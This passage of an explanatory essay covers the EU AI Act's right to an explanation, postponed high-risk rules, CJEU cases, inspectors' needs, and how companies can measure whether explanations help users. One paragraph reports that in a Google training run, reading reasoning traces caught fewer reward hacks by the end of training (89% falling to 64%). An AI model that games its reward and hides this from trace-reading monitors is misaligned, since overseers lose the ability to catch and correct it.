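Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain a high-risk AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, stresses that this duty falls on the organisation using the system, such as an employer, not its maker. High-risk uses include many in hiring, education and essential services.

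It is unclear how much people can currently do with this right. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the AI Act as generally applicable from 2 August 2026. Shortly before the Act became applicable, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, along with most duties of the companies that make or use them, until 2 December 2027. The regulation did not postpone Article 86.

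On a plain reading, people have therefore had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the rules that define which systems it covers don't yet apply, and a court may decide that the right has no practical effect until they do.

Even if the right already works, two duties that would support it don't apply yet. The makers of high-risk systems don't yet have to give employers the information they would need for an explanation. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) records that the delay also covers employers' duty to tell people about their use of such systems. A job applicant might therefore be entitled to ask why an AI system ranked them low before anyone has to tell them that it ranked them.

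National courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86 in two cases. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in May that neither could yet succeed under Article 86. In one, a Bulgarian customer who didn't pay his phone bills argues that the article covers the company's automatic calculation of fees (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making*, 2025).

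In the other case, according to EU Law Radar, a court asks whether an expert's check of the AI's result is enough. If the CJEU says yes, people could get a human check without any reasons. That might satisfy some of the British respondents who wanted humans to make decisions, but a rejected applicant still wouldn't know which fact to dispute.

### Explanations for inspectors and researchers

Inspectors also need explanations, and they can spend days on material that no customer would read. The 2026 regulation lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission, order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. The office can impose daily penalties on a company that gives incomplete explanations during an inspection. These powers cover only systems the office supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

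An inspector looking for discrimination would want to compare thousands of decisions, using a record of the data and rules that produced each one. Friendly explanations of the decisions would be a poor substitute for that record, and customers' ratings of the explanations would not show whether the company had kept it.

The value of written reasoning to alignment researchers depends on what it lets them catch, not on public demand for it. In Google's small run, a perfect reader of every trace could have found about 89% of the hacks at the start of training but only 64% at the end. This drop shows that a careless training method can reduce that value.

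### Where else the effort could go

Even a helpful feature may not be the best use of a company's money. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions about household bills each month and gets 50,000 of them wrong. People open explanations for 10% of answers, and an explanation lets them catch 20% of the mistakes they would otherwise have missed. If they would have missed every mistake without it, the feature catches:

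50,000 × 10% × 20% = 1,000 mistakes a month

Raising the chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 95.2% would prevent 2,000 mistakes, twice as many. But if people noticed when an answer looked odd and opened the explanation for half of the wrong ones, the feature would catch 5,000. Which project is better depends on when and how often people open explanations, and a poll about whether explanations are important doesn't measure either.

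Accuracy can't always replace explanations, though. A lender that cuts its wrongful refusals from 2% to 1% does a lot of good, but the applicants it still wrongly refuses need a way to challenge the decision.

A research funder may face a harder choice between studying the inside of models, building better monitoring programs, and testing models for dangerous behaviour. That choice should depend mainly on how much each project would improve the chance of catching a harmful model, and the public has no special knowledge of that.

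The public does have authority over other questions that affect research. People can say which decisions they would not hand to a system that can't give reasons, and which mistakes they think are worst. If a jury decided that no court should use an unexplained system to set bail, researchers would have a good reason to work on explanations for bail decisions. They would still have to work out which methods could produce accurate explanations.

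Parker's argument about public licence also gives funders and governments a practical reason to listen to the public, since people can't benefit from an AI system they refuse to use. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided a joke-recommending AI that seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. But the Tapestry employees described earlier accepted an opaque model more often than a simple one. Opacity evidently doesn't always put people off, so a government that fears rejection should test the service it plans to offer.

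### What to measure besides ratings

A company that adds explanations should still ask whether people like them, because people may abandon a product they find annoying. But it also needs to record what they do:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening rate | Explanations opened ÷ answers shown | People may open explanations because they are confused |
| Acceptance of right advice | Right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown | Someone who accepts everything scores 100% |
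| Acceptance of wrong advice | Wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown | Someone who rejects everything scores a perfect 0% |
| Corrections | Mistakes fixed ÷ mistakes shown | One serious mistake can matter more than ten small ones |

Suppose a company tests two formats on 1,000 answers each, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Users give format A an average rating of 4.5 and format B 4.1. With format A, they accept 92% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. With format B, they accept 90% and 50%. If rejecting a right answer costs a user £5 in wasted time and accepting a wrong one costs £50, the totals are:

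| | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 72 | 70 | £3,860 |
| Format B | 90 | 50 | £2,950 |

Users prefer format A, but format B saves them £910 per 1,000 answers. The two formats lead to almost the same number of bad decisions (142 and 140), so counting bad decisions alone would not have revealed this saving either.

For such a test, the company should assign the formats at random and compare everyone offered one format with everyone offered the other, whether or not they opened the explanation.

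The company also has to know which answers are wrong. Experts could check a random sample, but mistakes may be rare. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in how often people accept wrong answers takes about 90 wrong answers per format, so if one answer in ten is wrong, the experts would need to check about 900 answers per format. Planting mistakes in a test with volunteers who know that some answers will be wrong would be quicker, but the warning would probably make them more careful than usual.

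Opening rates are more informative when the company calculates them separately for right and wrong answers. If people open 10% of explanations in both cases, they aren't opening them more often when the answer is wrong, which is when explanations matter most. A rate of 5% for right answers and 40% for wrong ones would be much better, even if the overall rate were still low.

For loans and jobs, the best measure of an explanation is how many wrong decisions people overturn. A lender could also test whether its explanations meet the CJEU's standard by showing volunteers a made-up application and a refusal based on a false record, such as a repaid debt listed as unpaid. If most volunteers call the explanation clear but few find the false record, real applicants will probably struggle to challenge their refusals.
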